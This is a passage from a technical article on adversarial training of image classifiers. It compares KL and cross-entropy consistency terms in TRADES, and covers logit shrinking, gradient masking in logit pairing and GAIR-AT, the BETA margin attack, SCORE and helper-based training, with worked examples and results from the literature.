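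1. Every class other than A has a probability of at most 1/2 in p, because A has at least as much and the total is 1. The classes other than A and B therefore contribute at most half of their total probability in q.
2. For A and B, p favours A and q favours B (or they tie), so p_A q_A + p_B q_B is at most ½(p_A + p_B)(q_A + q_B). Since p_A + p_B is at most 1, this is at most half of q_A + q_B.
3. Adding the two contributions, the draws match with a probability of at most 1/2.
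4. The logarithm is concave, so −Σ p_k ln q_k is at least −ln(Σ p_k q_k), which is at least −ln(1/2) = ln 2.

Cross-entropy is KL plus the entropy of the clean output. For the pair (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), KL is 0.0008 and the entropy is 0.6929, so the cross-entropy is 0.6937, just above ln 2.

With two classes, T equals ln 2 minus the entropy of p, so the cross-entropy bound and the threshold are the same condition. The class can't change if KL plus entropy is below ln 2. With more classes, T is the better test. For example, the clean output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.80, which is above ln 2, so the cross-entropy bound guarantees nothing for it, but T guarantees the same class at any KL below 0.147.

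*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) also uses entropy. It bounds the accuracy a randomized classifier can lose under attack, using a formula that combines a Rényi divergence with the entropy of the classifier's output.

The choice between cross-entropy and KL in TRADES therefore matters. With cross-entropy, the clean loss plus the worst-case consistency term, divided by ln 2, is an upper bound on robust error for any number of classes. The usual KL version has no such bound. With β above 1, the cross-entropy version also avoids the equal-label counterexample from the previous section, because a score of zero no longer minimises the loss. Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy for the multi-class loss in their sweep over β, and *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) also describes TRADES as cross-entropy with the model's own prediction as a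 soft target.

The bound is loose when the model's outputs are not confident. If both outputs are (0.9, 0.1), cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is 0.47 even though nothing has changed. If both are uniform over ten classes, it is 3.3. Training can lower this penalty only by making the clean output more confident, even when its prediction is wrong. KL avoids this side effect but does not provide the bound.

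### Shrinking the logits

A model can lower its KL divergence without changing any predictions. Dividing all logits by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that engineers can therefore use temperature scaling to adjust a model's confidence without affecting its accuracy.

The outputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) strongly disagree. Dividing their logits by ten gives (0.555, 0.445) and (0.445, 0.555), which lowers KL from 1.76 to 0.024 even though the top classes still differ. The threshold T also falls, from 0.368 to 0.006, so KL remains at least four times T. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 falls from 3.0 to 1.03 but stays above 1, as the proof requires.

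In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) raised the temperature of a film-review classifier, which cut its average confidence from 97.08% to 50.00007% but left its accuracy at 88.96%. Two opposite predictions at that confidence would have a KL divergence of about 4 × 10⁻¹², so any fixed KL target would be meaningless for such a model.

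The clean cross-entropy in TRADES discourages shrinking, but not always enough. Suppose a two-class model gives the true class 0.9 on every clean input. On stable inputs the perturbed output is the same, and on unstable ones it is (0.1, 0.9). With β = 6, dividing the logits by ten has these effects on the TRADES loss:

| Input | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Unstable | 10.65 | 0.73 |

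Shrinking the logits lowers the average loss once about 5% of inputs are unstable, even though every unstable input stays unstable. The loss therefore rewards TRADES models for shrinking their logits. This doesn't prove that they do, because real training has better options, such as moving the decision boundary.

The available measurements are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust models from RobustBench with normally trained models of the same architectures. The robust models were generally less confident, even on clean images, whether their predictions were right or wrong. They were trained with many different methods, so the result isn't specific to TRADES. The most direct evidence on TRADES comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that it produced smaller margins than Mądry's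 method.

Low confidence can be appropriate for robust models because they make more mistakes on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the average calibration error (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy) was 0.19 for the robust models and 0.67 for the others. But lower confidence usually means a lower T, so the same KL provides less protection.

Architecture affects confidence too. Two of the CIFAR-10 architectures, each trained with and without adversarial examples, produced four models that were much less confident than the rest. One of these architectures normalises its features and final-layer weights, and the other averages three networks. Comparing KL values across architectures can therefore be misleading even when the training method is the same.

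### From one input to a whole dataset

Training reports usually give an average KL, not a value for each input. An average can still limit how often predictions change if few inputs have a very low T.

Let D be the worst-case KL for an input, meaning the true maximum over its perturbation set. If the prediction changes anywhere in the set, D is at least T. Now choose any positive number t. An input whose prediction changes must either have T below t or have D of at least t. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with D of at least t is at most the average of D divided by t. Therefore,

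disagreement rate ≤ (average D)/t + share of inputs with T below t.

A higher t reduces the first term and increases the second. For example, suppose the average worst-case KL is 0.01 and the clean outputs on a test set are divided as follows:

- 80% are (0.9, 0.1), with T = 0.368;
- 15% are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with T = 0.147;
- 4% are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with T = 0.025;
- 1% are (0.51, 0.49), with T = 0.0002.

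Setting t to 0.368 gives a bound of 2.7% + 20% = 22.7%, and setting it to 0.025 gives about 40%. Setting it to 0.147 gives the best bound of the three, 6.8% + 5% = 11.8%.

That is close to the best anyone could prove from the average alone. An attacker who could distribute the same total KL freely would start with the predictions that take the least KL to change. Changing all the predictions in the two least confident groups would use about a tenth of the total, and the rest would be enough to change another 6.1% of inputs from the second group, for a disagreement rate of 11.1%.

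Knowing D for each input would help far more. If D were 0.01 on every input, only the 1% of inputs that are near-ties could change class. An engineer should therefore check stability by comparing D with T for each input. In practice, D comes from a search that can underestimate it, and *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES training sometimes makes this problem worse.

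The bound also shows that many predictions can change even when the average KL is small. In the original TRADES experiments, attacks changed correct predictions on about 28% of test images. Changing that many would require an average worst-case KL of at least 0.10 if every clean output were (0.9, 0.1), but only 0.007 if every clean output were (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

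## Whether the smooth search finds changed predictions

TRADES lowers KL in the weight update and raises it in the inner search. The update should keep the predicted class the same, and a KL below the threshold T guarantees this. But the search should find inputs whose predicted class changes, and no value of KL is high enough to guarantee a change.

### A search in the wrong direction

In the cat, dog and fox example, suppose the true class is "cat", the clean input is 1 and the perturbation set runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The model predicts "dog" below 0.9 and "cat" above it.

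| Input | Prediction | KL from clean output | Cross-entropy for "cat" | "Dog" logit minus "cat" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | dog | 0.0228 | 0.86 | 0.2 |
| 0.85 | dog | 0.0128 | 0.80 | 0.1 |
| 1.00 | cat | 0 | 0.64 | −0.2 |
| 1.20 | cat | 0.0221 | 0.47 | −0.6 |

An exact search for the highest KL would choose 0.8 by a small margin and find the changed prediction, but PGD may not. KL is zero at the clean input and rises on both sides, so PGD climbs whichever side its random start is on. Half the time, the noise puts the starting point slightly above 1, and PGD ends at 1.2, where the model is more confident in "cat" than at the clean input.

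Any smooth model has the same symmetry close to the clean input, because KL there is approximately ½ rᵀHr, which has the same value for r and −r. A search on cross-entropy with the true label avoids the problem because the gradient of that loss is not zero at the clean input. Following it lowers the probability of "cat" from the first step.

Even an exact KL search can miss a changed prediction. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the perturbation set around a very dark or very bright pixel is lopsided. If the set in the example ran from 0.85 to 1.2, the highest KL would be at 1.2, although the prediction changes at 0.85.

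Searching in the wrong direction probably does less harm in training than in testing. If the model is nearly linear around the input, lowering the KL at 1.2 also makes the outputs steadier on the other side of the input. But a tester whose search ended at 1.2 would wrongly count the input as stable.

### Maximising an upper bound

Robey and colleagues make a more general objection to the worst-case cross-entropy in Mądry's method. Minimising an upper bound on the error forces the error down, but maximising the bound doesn't force it up, because the bound can be very large while the error is zero. An attacker should therefore maximise a lower bound on the error, or the error itself.

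One of their examples has ten classes. One perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. Another gives the true class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. Cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first perturbation and 0.71 for the second, so a search that maximises cross-entropy picks the first, even though only the second makes the prediction wrong.

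Robey and colleagues also show this in a linear model. The input has two coordinates, the three logits are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and the true class has the logit −x₂. The clean input is (0, −1), and an attacker can move it by up to 0.8 in any direction. Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the prediction is still correct. At (0.57, −0.43), the logits are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the prediction is wrong, but cross-entropy is only 0.92, compared with 0.97 at (0, −0.2). Cross-entropy rises with the combined probability of the wrong classes, but the prediction changes only when one of them overtakes the true class.

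KL does better in this model. It is highest near (0.75, −0.72), where the logits are about 0.72, −0.75 and 0.75, so an exact KL search would find a changed prediction. Cross-entropy worked better in the cat example, so neither is always the right quantity to maximise.

### Random noise instead of a search

Stability training, a noise-based method that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2016, scored 0.15% on CIFAR-10 in the TRADES comparison, while TRADES scored 49.14% even at β = 1. Zhang and colleagues retrained stability training with the same network, batch size and learning rate as TRADES.

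A rough calculation shows why noise is a poor substitute. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose a model's score is their sum and an attacker can change each value by one unit. Changing them all in the same direction moves the score by 3,072, but choosing each direction at random typically moves it by only about √3,072, or 55. Training on random noise would therefore typically expose this model to about 1/55 of the worst change in its score.

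A weak search isn't enough either. An older form of adversarial training used a one-step attack and could not withstand multi-step PGD, so Zhang and colleagues retrained it with the same ten-step search as TRADES, and it reached 45.89%.

### Adversarial logit pairing

A model can score well against a search because its predictions are stable throughout the perturbation set, or because its loss gradients no longer lead to the inputs where the prediction changes. The second case is called gradient masking, and it makes the model look more robust than it is.

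The best-known warning comes from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), a method similar to TRADES. It trains on both clean and perturbed images and penalizes the squared difference between their logits. Kannan et al. reasoned that ordinary adversarial training teaches a model that x and x′ have the same label, but not that x′ is more similar to x than to other images of the same class.

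The penalty raised accuracy under PGD from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN. The largest reported gain was on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. With a radius of 16/255, accuracy was 27.9% with the penalty, 3.9% for the same training without it, and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. Each ImageNet figure is the lowest accuracy across eight kinds of attack, all designed to make the model predict a particular wrong class.

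However, those attacks took at most ten steps, and each step changed a pixel by at most 2/255. Ten such steps add up to 20/255, so an attack could just about get from the original image to the edge of the perturbation set and had little chance to correct a bad start.

Another suspicious result came from pairing random clean images, which usually belonged to different classes. Kannan and colleagues were surprised to find that this gave high robustness on MNIST and SVHN. They suspected that the penalty was making the logits smaller, and on MNIST, penalising the size of the logits directly worked even better. But as the previous section explained, shrinking the logits can't by itself make a model more robust.

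In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) began with the evaluation code that Kannan and colleagues had released. They raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100, which lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. The ImageNet model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

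Plots of the loss around test images suggested a reason. The surface was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary model's, and the loss was lower close to the original image. PGD needed more steps to succeed, but at the full radius the model was no more robust than one with no defence.

The 0.6% applies only to the models in the public code release, which Engstrom and colleagues attacked. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said the published figures came from different, unreleased models. The re-evaluation didn't establish how those models would have scored. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), by Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, extended the criticism to logit pairing methods in general.

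Zhang and colleagues distinguish TRADES from adversarial logit pairing because TRADES searches for a large difference between outputs instead of a high loss on the label, and because it replaces the squared distance with a calibrated loss, but neither difference rules out gradient masking.

### How often TRADES masks gradients

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* tested for masking directly, mostly on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with a radius of 8/255 and a ten-step search. It counted a run as unstable if accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An attack that uses gradients should normally lower accuracy more than one that doesn't, so a gap this large in the opposite direction is good evidence of masking.

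The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten at a learning rate of 0.1.

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 3 with batches of 128, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 eliminated the unstable runs, but at β = 1 all ten runs remained unstable. Lowering the rate during training didn't solve the problem at β = 1 either. In three such runs with batches of 256, average accuracy was 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

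Masking was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where it occurred in one of six runs at β = 1 and in none at β = 3 or 6. The original TRADES results were on CIFAR-10, and the best of them used β = 6, so masking probably doesn't explain them. Results on harder datasets with a low β are more suspect.

Two CIFAR-100 runs with identical settings (β = 3, batches of 256) and different random seeds show what masking looks like:

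| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| AutoAttack's PGD on cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| AutoAttack's PGD on the logit ratio | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| Full AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

In the regular run, changing the loss that PGD maximises lowers accuracy by 2.65 points, so PGD with cross-entropy misses some changed predictions even when the gradients are informative. In the unstable run, Square Attack lowers accuracy by over 6 points more than either version of PGD, which suggests that the gradients are misleading. Someone comparing the two models by ten-step PGD would choose the unstable one, although it is about half as robust under AutoAttack.

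### What goes wrong, and a remedy

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) was used to detect masking during training. It estimates how much further the loss could rise within the perturbation set if its slope stayed the same. FOSC is zero if the search has reached a point where the loss is flat or the corner of the set to which the gradient points. A high value suggests that the search could have raised the loss further. When masking began, FOSC rose sharply and the gradients from different steps of the search became less aligned, while PGD accuracy barely changed.

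At about the same time, the model sometimes classified perturbed training images more accurately than clean ones. The authors think it had overfitted to the perturbations from the KL search. The symmetry of KL may also contribute, because a KL search can move an image towards its correct class, as in the move from 1 to 1.2 in the cat example. The gradient of the KL term spiked in several batches when the trouble started, while the gradient of the clean cross-entropy stayed fairly steady.

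The most informative experiment kept KL in the weight update but ran the search on cross-entropy with the true label, and the instability almost disappeared. The average gap between PGD and AutoAttack was 4.2 points, about the same as in regular TRADES runs (4.3) and far below the 14.7 points in unstable ones. This suggests that the KL search, rather than the KL penalty, causes the problem. However, clean accuracy was 50.3%, down from 53.4% in regular runs. Earlier results on logit pairing also show that searching with a label doesn't always prevent masking.

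The authors prefer a remedy that leaves the search alone. Some unstable runs had recovered without help, apparently after an unusually large weight update, so they tried to trigger such updates deliberately:

1. Measure FOSC on the validation images after each epoch.
2. If it exceeds a set threshold, add Gaussian noise to the training images in the first ten batches of the next epoch.
3. Never select a checkpoint whose FOSC is above the threshold.

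On the seeds that had produced unstable runs, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, which matches regular runs, and lowered PGD accuracy from 27.6% to 24.5%. Adversarial weight perturbation, an existing technique for smoothing the loss surface, did not help. All 20 runs with it, at β = 1 and β = 3, were unstable.

### Masking without KL

A method without a KL term can also appear to mask gradients. GAIR-AT (Geometry Aware Instance Reweighted Adversarial Training) minimises the cross-entropy on perturbed images, as Mądry's method does, but gives each image a weight based on how many steps PGD needs to make the model misclassify it. With a limit of ten steps, the weight is almost 1 if the model is already wrong on the clean image, 0.5 if PGD needs five steps, and about 0.00005 if PGD needs all ten or never succeeds.

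Yang and colleagues tested GAIR-AT on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 67.27% under 20-step PGD, almost 9 points higher than any other method in the comparison, but 46.41% under AutoAttack, the lowest in the comparison. The difference in accuracy between the two attacks was 20.9 points for GAIR-AT, compared with 6.0 for MART and 2.5 for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, the difference for GAIR-AT was 6.4 points.

The weighting may be partly responsible. Once PGD fails to find a changed prediction for an image, training gives that image almost no weight, even if a changed prediction exists.

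### Attacking the margin

Robey and colleagues propose separate objectives for the search and the weight update. The search maximises the negative margin, which is the logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the true class. The update minimises cross-entropy at the perturbation the search found. They call this a non-zero-sum game because the attacker no longer maximises the quantity the defender minimises.

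Their Proposition 1 states that the margin search solves the original yes-or-no problem exactly. The search maximizes the negative margin, which is a wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit, over all wrong classes and all allowed perturbations. If the maximum is positive, some wrong class has overtaken the true one, so the perturbation causes a mistake. If it is negative, the true class stays ahead under every allowed perturbation, so none causes a mistake. A value of zero is a tie. The margin is also differentiable wherever the logits are.

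In the cat example, the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit is 1.8 − 2x. Its slope is the same everywhere, so gradient steps lead directly to 0.8 from any starting point. In Robey's linear model, the margin search finds the mistake at (0.57, −0.43) that cross-entropy misses.

The proof doesn't depend on the label being correct. If the model's prediction on the clean input replaces the true class, the same search looks for changed predictions and needs no labels. It could therefore supply perturbations for a consistency term, with KL used only for the weight update.

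However, Proposition 1 is about the true maximum, which gradient steps on a neural network may not reach. A bumpy surface can mislead a margin search too, so a better objective doesn't rule out gradient masking.

### BETA's results and cost

The algorithm, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class, projecting the result back into the perturbation set after every step, and keeps the perturbation with the highest negative margin. Robey and colleagues used it to train models and to test existing ones.

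They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. The table shows clean accuracy at the best checkpoint, and accuracy under AutoAttack's self-tuning version of PGD at the best and last checkpoints. Mądry's method, TRADES and MART used ten search steps.

| Training method | Clean, best | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method | 83.71% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
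| TRADES | 81.64% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART | 78.80% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA's main advantage is that it largely avoids robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines. Under 40-step PGD, robust accuracy fell from 47.76% at the best checkpoint to 42.92% at the last for TRADES, and from 45.22% to 45.00% for ten-step BETA. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong surrogate in the search. The results fit that explanation, but BETA also does far more searching than the other methods, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the surrogate from that of the extra searching.

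At the best checkpoints, ten-step BETA is no more robust than Mądry's method, though its clean accuracy is higher. With 20 steps, it beats MART by a quarter of a point. The gain would probably be larger if optimizing the exact objective found many mistakes that cross-entropy misses.

Robey and colleagues acknowledge that training with BETA takes much more computation than training with PGD or TRADES. With ten classes, ten steps of BETA require 90 gradient computations per image, nine times as many as ten-step PGD. With 100 classes, they would require 990.

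The evidence for BETA is stronger when it is used as a test. On nine leading RobustBench models, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's, and BETA ran about five times faster on average. But AutoAttack's targeted attack, which also tries particular wrong classes, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine models with the same number of steps. BETA's advantage over PGD therefore seems to come from targeting logit gaps, which other attacks also do. The nine models had already held up reasonably well under AutoAttack, so the comparison doesn't show how well BETA would work on models with severe masking.

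### The defence of KL

Supporters of KL can reply that an imperfect search is good enough if training works and the final test is strong. In Yang's comparison, TRADES had one of the smallest gaps between PGD and AutoAttack. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered the original TRADES models' accuracy by only about 0.2 points at both β = 1 and β = 6. If the search were failing badly, a stronger attack should have lowered accuracy much more, as it did with logit pairing.

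The argument from robust overfitting is also much weaker with early stopping. When engineers keep the best checkpoint instead of the last, TRADES scores only one point below ten-step BETA under the self-tuning PGD and takes much less computation to train.

This defence is convincing for TRADES at β = 6 on CIFAR-10, but not in every setting. More gradient steps may not expose masking. In the unstable CIFAR-100 run, AutoAttack's two versions of PGD still left accuracy about 7 points higher than Square Attack did. Early stopping can make masking worse if engineers choose the checkpoint by its PGD accuracy, because masking inflates that score. They can guard against this by running Square Attack on some validation images or by rejecting checkpoints with a high FOSC.

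## Whether outputs should be similar under perturbation

Even with a perfect inner search, training on KL pushes a model towards identical outputs across the perturbation set, although a stable prediction requires only the same top class. Whether this stronger condition is harmless depends on how the true labels vary within the set.

### Labels, probabilities and outputs

Three assumptions are easy to confuse here:

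- Constant label: the most likely true class is the same everywhere in the perturbation set.
- Constant probabilities: the true probability of every class is the same everywhere in the set.
- Constant output: the model's whole output distribution should be the same everywhere in the set.

Minimizing the disagreement indicator makes sense if the perturbation doesn't change the true label. Minimizing KL pushes the model to keep its predicted probabilities constant as well, which is correct for an accurate model only if the true probabilities also stay constant.

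A perturbation can change the right probabilities without changing the right label. Suppose 95 of 100 readers see a handwritten digit as a 4. A small change to the ink partly closes the gap at the top, and now only 65 see a 4, while 35 see a 9. The best answer is still 4, but a good model should give it a lower probability. If the model matches the readers, giving "4" a probability of 0.95 before the change and 0.65 after, the disagreement indicator is 0, but the KL divergence is 0.26, which adds 1.58 to the TRADES loss at β = 6.

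Suppose these two images are equally common, make up the whole dataset and are each other's only perturbation. The TRADES loss at β = 6 is lowest when the model gives "4" a probability of 0.81 on the clear image and 0.80 on the ambiguous one. Both predictions are still correct, so accuracy doesn't drop, but the outputs no longer show that one image is much harder to read than the other.

### Stripes of alternating labels

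In the striped example from the TRADES paper, even the label varies within every perturbation set. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error, follows the stripes, so its robust error is 1, compared with 1/2 for a classifier that always predicts the same class.

Zhang and colleagues state that their two-class objective tends to the Bayes classifier as λ goes to infinity and to the constant classifier as λ goes to zero. This is true of the loss in their theorem but not of the KL version. The table gives the lowest loss for a constant score and for a score that follows the stripes with the same confidence everywhere. The theorem's rows use the base-2 logistic loss, and the others use natural logarithms.

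| Consistency term | Constant | Stripes | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem's term, λ = 100 (light) | 2.00 | 1.13 | stripes |
| Theorem's term, λ = 0.01 (heavy) | 1.01 | 2.00 | constant |
| KL, β = 6 | 0.693 | 0.673 | stripes |
| KL, β = 60 | 0.693 | 0.691 | stripes |
| Cross-entropy, β = 6 | 2.55 | 4.83 | constant |

A heavy KL term makes the model less confident, but the model still relies on the stripes. The true class gets a probability of 0.52 at β = 6 and 0.502 at β = 60. Raising this probability slightly above 0.5 lowers the clean cross-entropy in proportion to the increase, but raises the KL term only in proportion to the square of the increase, so a small enough increase always reduces the total loss. The robust error therefore stays at 1 however large β is.

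Whether that is a fault depends on what the prediction at a perturbed point should match. If it should match that point's true label, the classifier that follows the stripes is never wrong and the constant classifier is wrong half the time.

### How far apart the classes are

Real images may be very different from the stripes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that images of different classes in the datasets they examined are usually separated by more than twice the perturbation radius. For CIFAR-10 at the usual radius, this means they differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value.

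If images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can be accurate and robust on the images in the dataset. Take two classes and let d₊ and d₋ be the distances from an input to the nearest positive and the nearest negative image. The classifier predicts "positive" when d₋ − d₊ is above zero. On a positive image, d₊ is 0 and d₋ is more than 2ε. A perturbation of size ε changes each distance by at most ε, so the difference stays above zero and the prediction doesn't change.

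The score d₋ − d₊ also changes at a limited rate as the input moves, a property called local Lipschitzness. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues use functions of this kind to prove that there is no inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy on benchmark datasets. They attribute the trade-off seen in practice to training methods that don't limit the rate of change or that generalise poorly. In their experiments, combining robust training with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, improved generalisation.

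The existence of a robust classifier doesn't mean that anyone can learn it from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this point with a family of data distributions. Each has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a learning algorithm can find a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. These two facts don't imply that an algorithm can also learn the robust classifier.

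### Perturbations that change the true label

Separation concerns the distances between images in the dataset and doesn't determine what a person would see in the altered images between them. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes small changes to images that altered the class according to human labellers but left the model's prediction the same. Some of the attacked models came with a correct proof that no perturbation of that size could change the prediction, and their predictions were wrong because they stayed the same.

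These results are compatible with well-separated classes. If every cat image in the dataset is more than 2ε from every dog image, no altered image can be within ε of both a cat image and a dog image from the dataset. But an altered image within ε of a cat image may still look like a dog to a person.

Tramèr and colleagues found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models less accurate on images whose true label had changed. They traced the problem to overly robust features in standard datasets, which predict the label but can stay the same when the true label changes. A model can do well on the dataset by relying on such features.

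The problem is that the perturbation set contains images that should get a different answer from the original image. A better surrogate wouldn't solve this, because the disagreement indicator it approximates also penalises a model for correctly changing its answer. AutoAttack doesn't reveal the problem either, since it scores the perturbed prediction against the original label.

### Following the data instead of staying constant

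In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) accept that the label is constant across the perturbation set but object to the assumption that the probabilities are constant too, calling it "an overcorrection towards smoothness".

Let t and t′ be the true class probabilities at the clean and perturbed inputs, and let q be the model's output at the perturbed input. Mądry's objective amounts to minimising the largest KL(t||q) over the perturbation set. A model that output the true probabilities everywhere would have q = t′, which doesn't minimise this objective when t′ differs from t. In the digit example, a model that matched the readers exactly would have a loss of 0.26 on the clear image, while one that output 0.95 on both versions would have a loss of zero.

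Pang and colleagues replace t with t′, so the loss becomes the largest KL(t′||q), which they call SCORE (Self-Consistent Robust Error). A model that matches the true probabilities at every point now has zero loss. In a toy problem with one-dimensional inputs and 60,000 training samples, a small network trained on SCORE came close to the true probabilities, while one trained on Mądry's objective did not.

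Pang and colleagues knew t′ in the toy problem, but nobody knows it for real images. The inner search would also depend on how t′ changes with the input. They tried to estimate this with generative models, but the estimates were too noisy to use.

### What the triangle inequality adds

Pang and colleagues get around the problem by measuring differences with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

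D(t′, q) ≤ D(t′, t) + D(t, q).

The left side is the SCORE loss at one perturbed input. Taking the largest value over each perturbation set and averaging over inputs gives

SCORE ≤ M + C,

where M is Mądry's objective measured with D, and C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities. Nobody needs to know C to use this bound, because C doesn't depend on the model. Lowering M lowers the upper limit on SCORE, and M doesn't involve t′.

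The same step fails for KL. Suppose t is (0.9, 0.1), t′ is (0.5, 0.5) and q is (0.99, 0.01). KL(t′||t) is 0.511 and KL(t||q) is 0.144, for a total of 0.655, but KL(t′||q) is 1.614. The gap grows without limit as q's second probability approaches zero. The ℓ₁ distance, which adds up the absolute differences, is 0.8 from t′ to t and 0.18 from t to q, and these sum to the 0.98 from t′ to q.

The triangle inequality also shows that SCORE is at least |M − C|. Once M is below C, lowering M further therefore raises this lower bound. In another toy run, C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when M reached roughly that value. Pang and colleagues suggest that this could explain robust overfitting, though they don't consider the explanation conclusive. An engineer can't use C as a stopping point on real images because its value is unknown.

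The theory counts against KL less than the failed step suggests. By Pinsker's inequality, the ℓ₁ version of SCORE differs from its C by at most √(2M), where M is Mądry's ordinary KL objective. Pang and colleagues trained their main models on squared error, which isn't a distance either. The guarantee for squared error has the same form, since the Euclidean version of SCORE differs from its C by at most √M. These bounds alone give little reason to prefer squared error over KL.

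### Squared error in practice

The models Pang and colleagues trained on real images don't follow the data distribution in the way SCORE describes. Their training uses the standard objectives with squared error in place of KL. For TRADES, the consistency term still compares the outputs on x and x′ and is zero only when they are identical.

Squared error and KL treat harmless drops in confidence differently. If a two-class model's probability for the top class falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the prediction stays the same, whereas a fall from 0.55 to 0.46 changes it. Squared error is 0.016 in both cases, but KL is 0.071 for the harmless drop and 0.016 for the other, so it penalises the harmless drop more than four times as heavily.

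The table compares KL and squared-error losses. In the ResNet-18 rows, the squared-error models also used clipped loss values. The other rows compare an existing KL-based recipe with squared error at β = 4, both with a million generated images.

| Dataset and network | Clean: KL | Clean: squared error | AutoAttack: KL | AutoAttack: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Mądry's method | 82.46% | 82.80% | 48.39% | 49.63% |
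| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, TRADES | 81.47% | 83.75% | 49.14% | 49.57% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 85.97% | 88.10% | 60.73% | 61.51% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 86.94% | 88.57% | 63.58% | 63.74% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.18% | 62.08% | 30.81% | 31.40% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 60.46% | 63.99% | 33.49% | 33.65% |

Squared error does better in every comparison, mostly by raising clean accuracy. The large models also used half the epochs and half the batch size of the KL recipe, which makes the result more impressive. But part of the gain came with the lower β. At β = 6, the WideResNet-28-10 averaged 86.64% clean accuracy and 60.78% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, only slightly better than the KL recipe. The ResNet-18 result for TRADES is stronger evidence for squared error because β was 6 with both losses, although Pang and colleagues used a different learning rate for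 each.

The true distances, to which the theory applies most directly, did worse. In a test with Mądry's method at a learning rate of 0.1, clean accuracy was 58.51% with the ℓ₁ distance, 80.59% with squared error and 82.74% with KL. Pang and colleagues attribute the worse results to distances growing too slowly as the error grows.

### Excessive margins and helper examples

Too much consistency can also push the decision boundary too far from the training images, into regions that belong to another class. HAT (helper-based adversarial training), which Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli introduced in 2022, tries to limit these excessive margins. (A margin here is a distance in the input space, whereas Kim and colleagues measured a difference in probabilities.) As Yang and colleagues describe it, HAT keeps the TRADES loss and adds a term for a "helper example":

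1. Run PGD to find the perturbed input x′.
2. Continue in the same direction for the same distance again, to x + 2(x′ − x). This is the helper.
3. Ask a separate model, trained only on clean images, to classify x′.
4. Add a cross-entropy loss that trains the robust model to give the helper that label.

In the cat, dog and fox example, x is 1, x′ is 0.8 and the helper is 0.6. Suppose the separate model labels 0.8 as "dog". TRADES raises the weight w above 3.25, where the model labels both 1 and 0.8 as "cat". If w rose above 4, the model would label 0.6 as "cat" too. The helper term discourages this, so it favours a boundary between 0.6 and 0.8.

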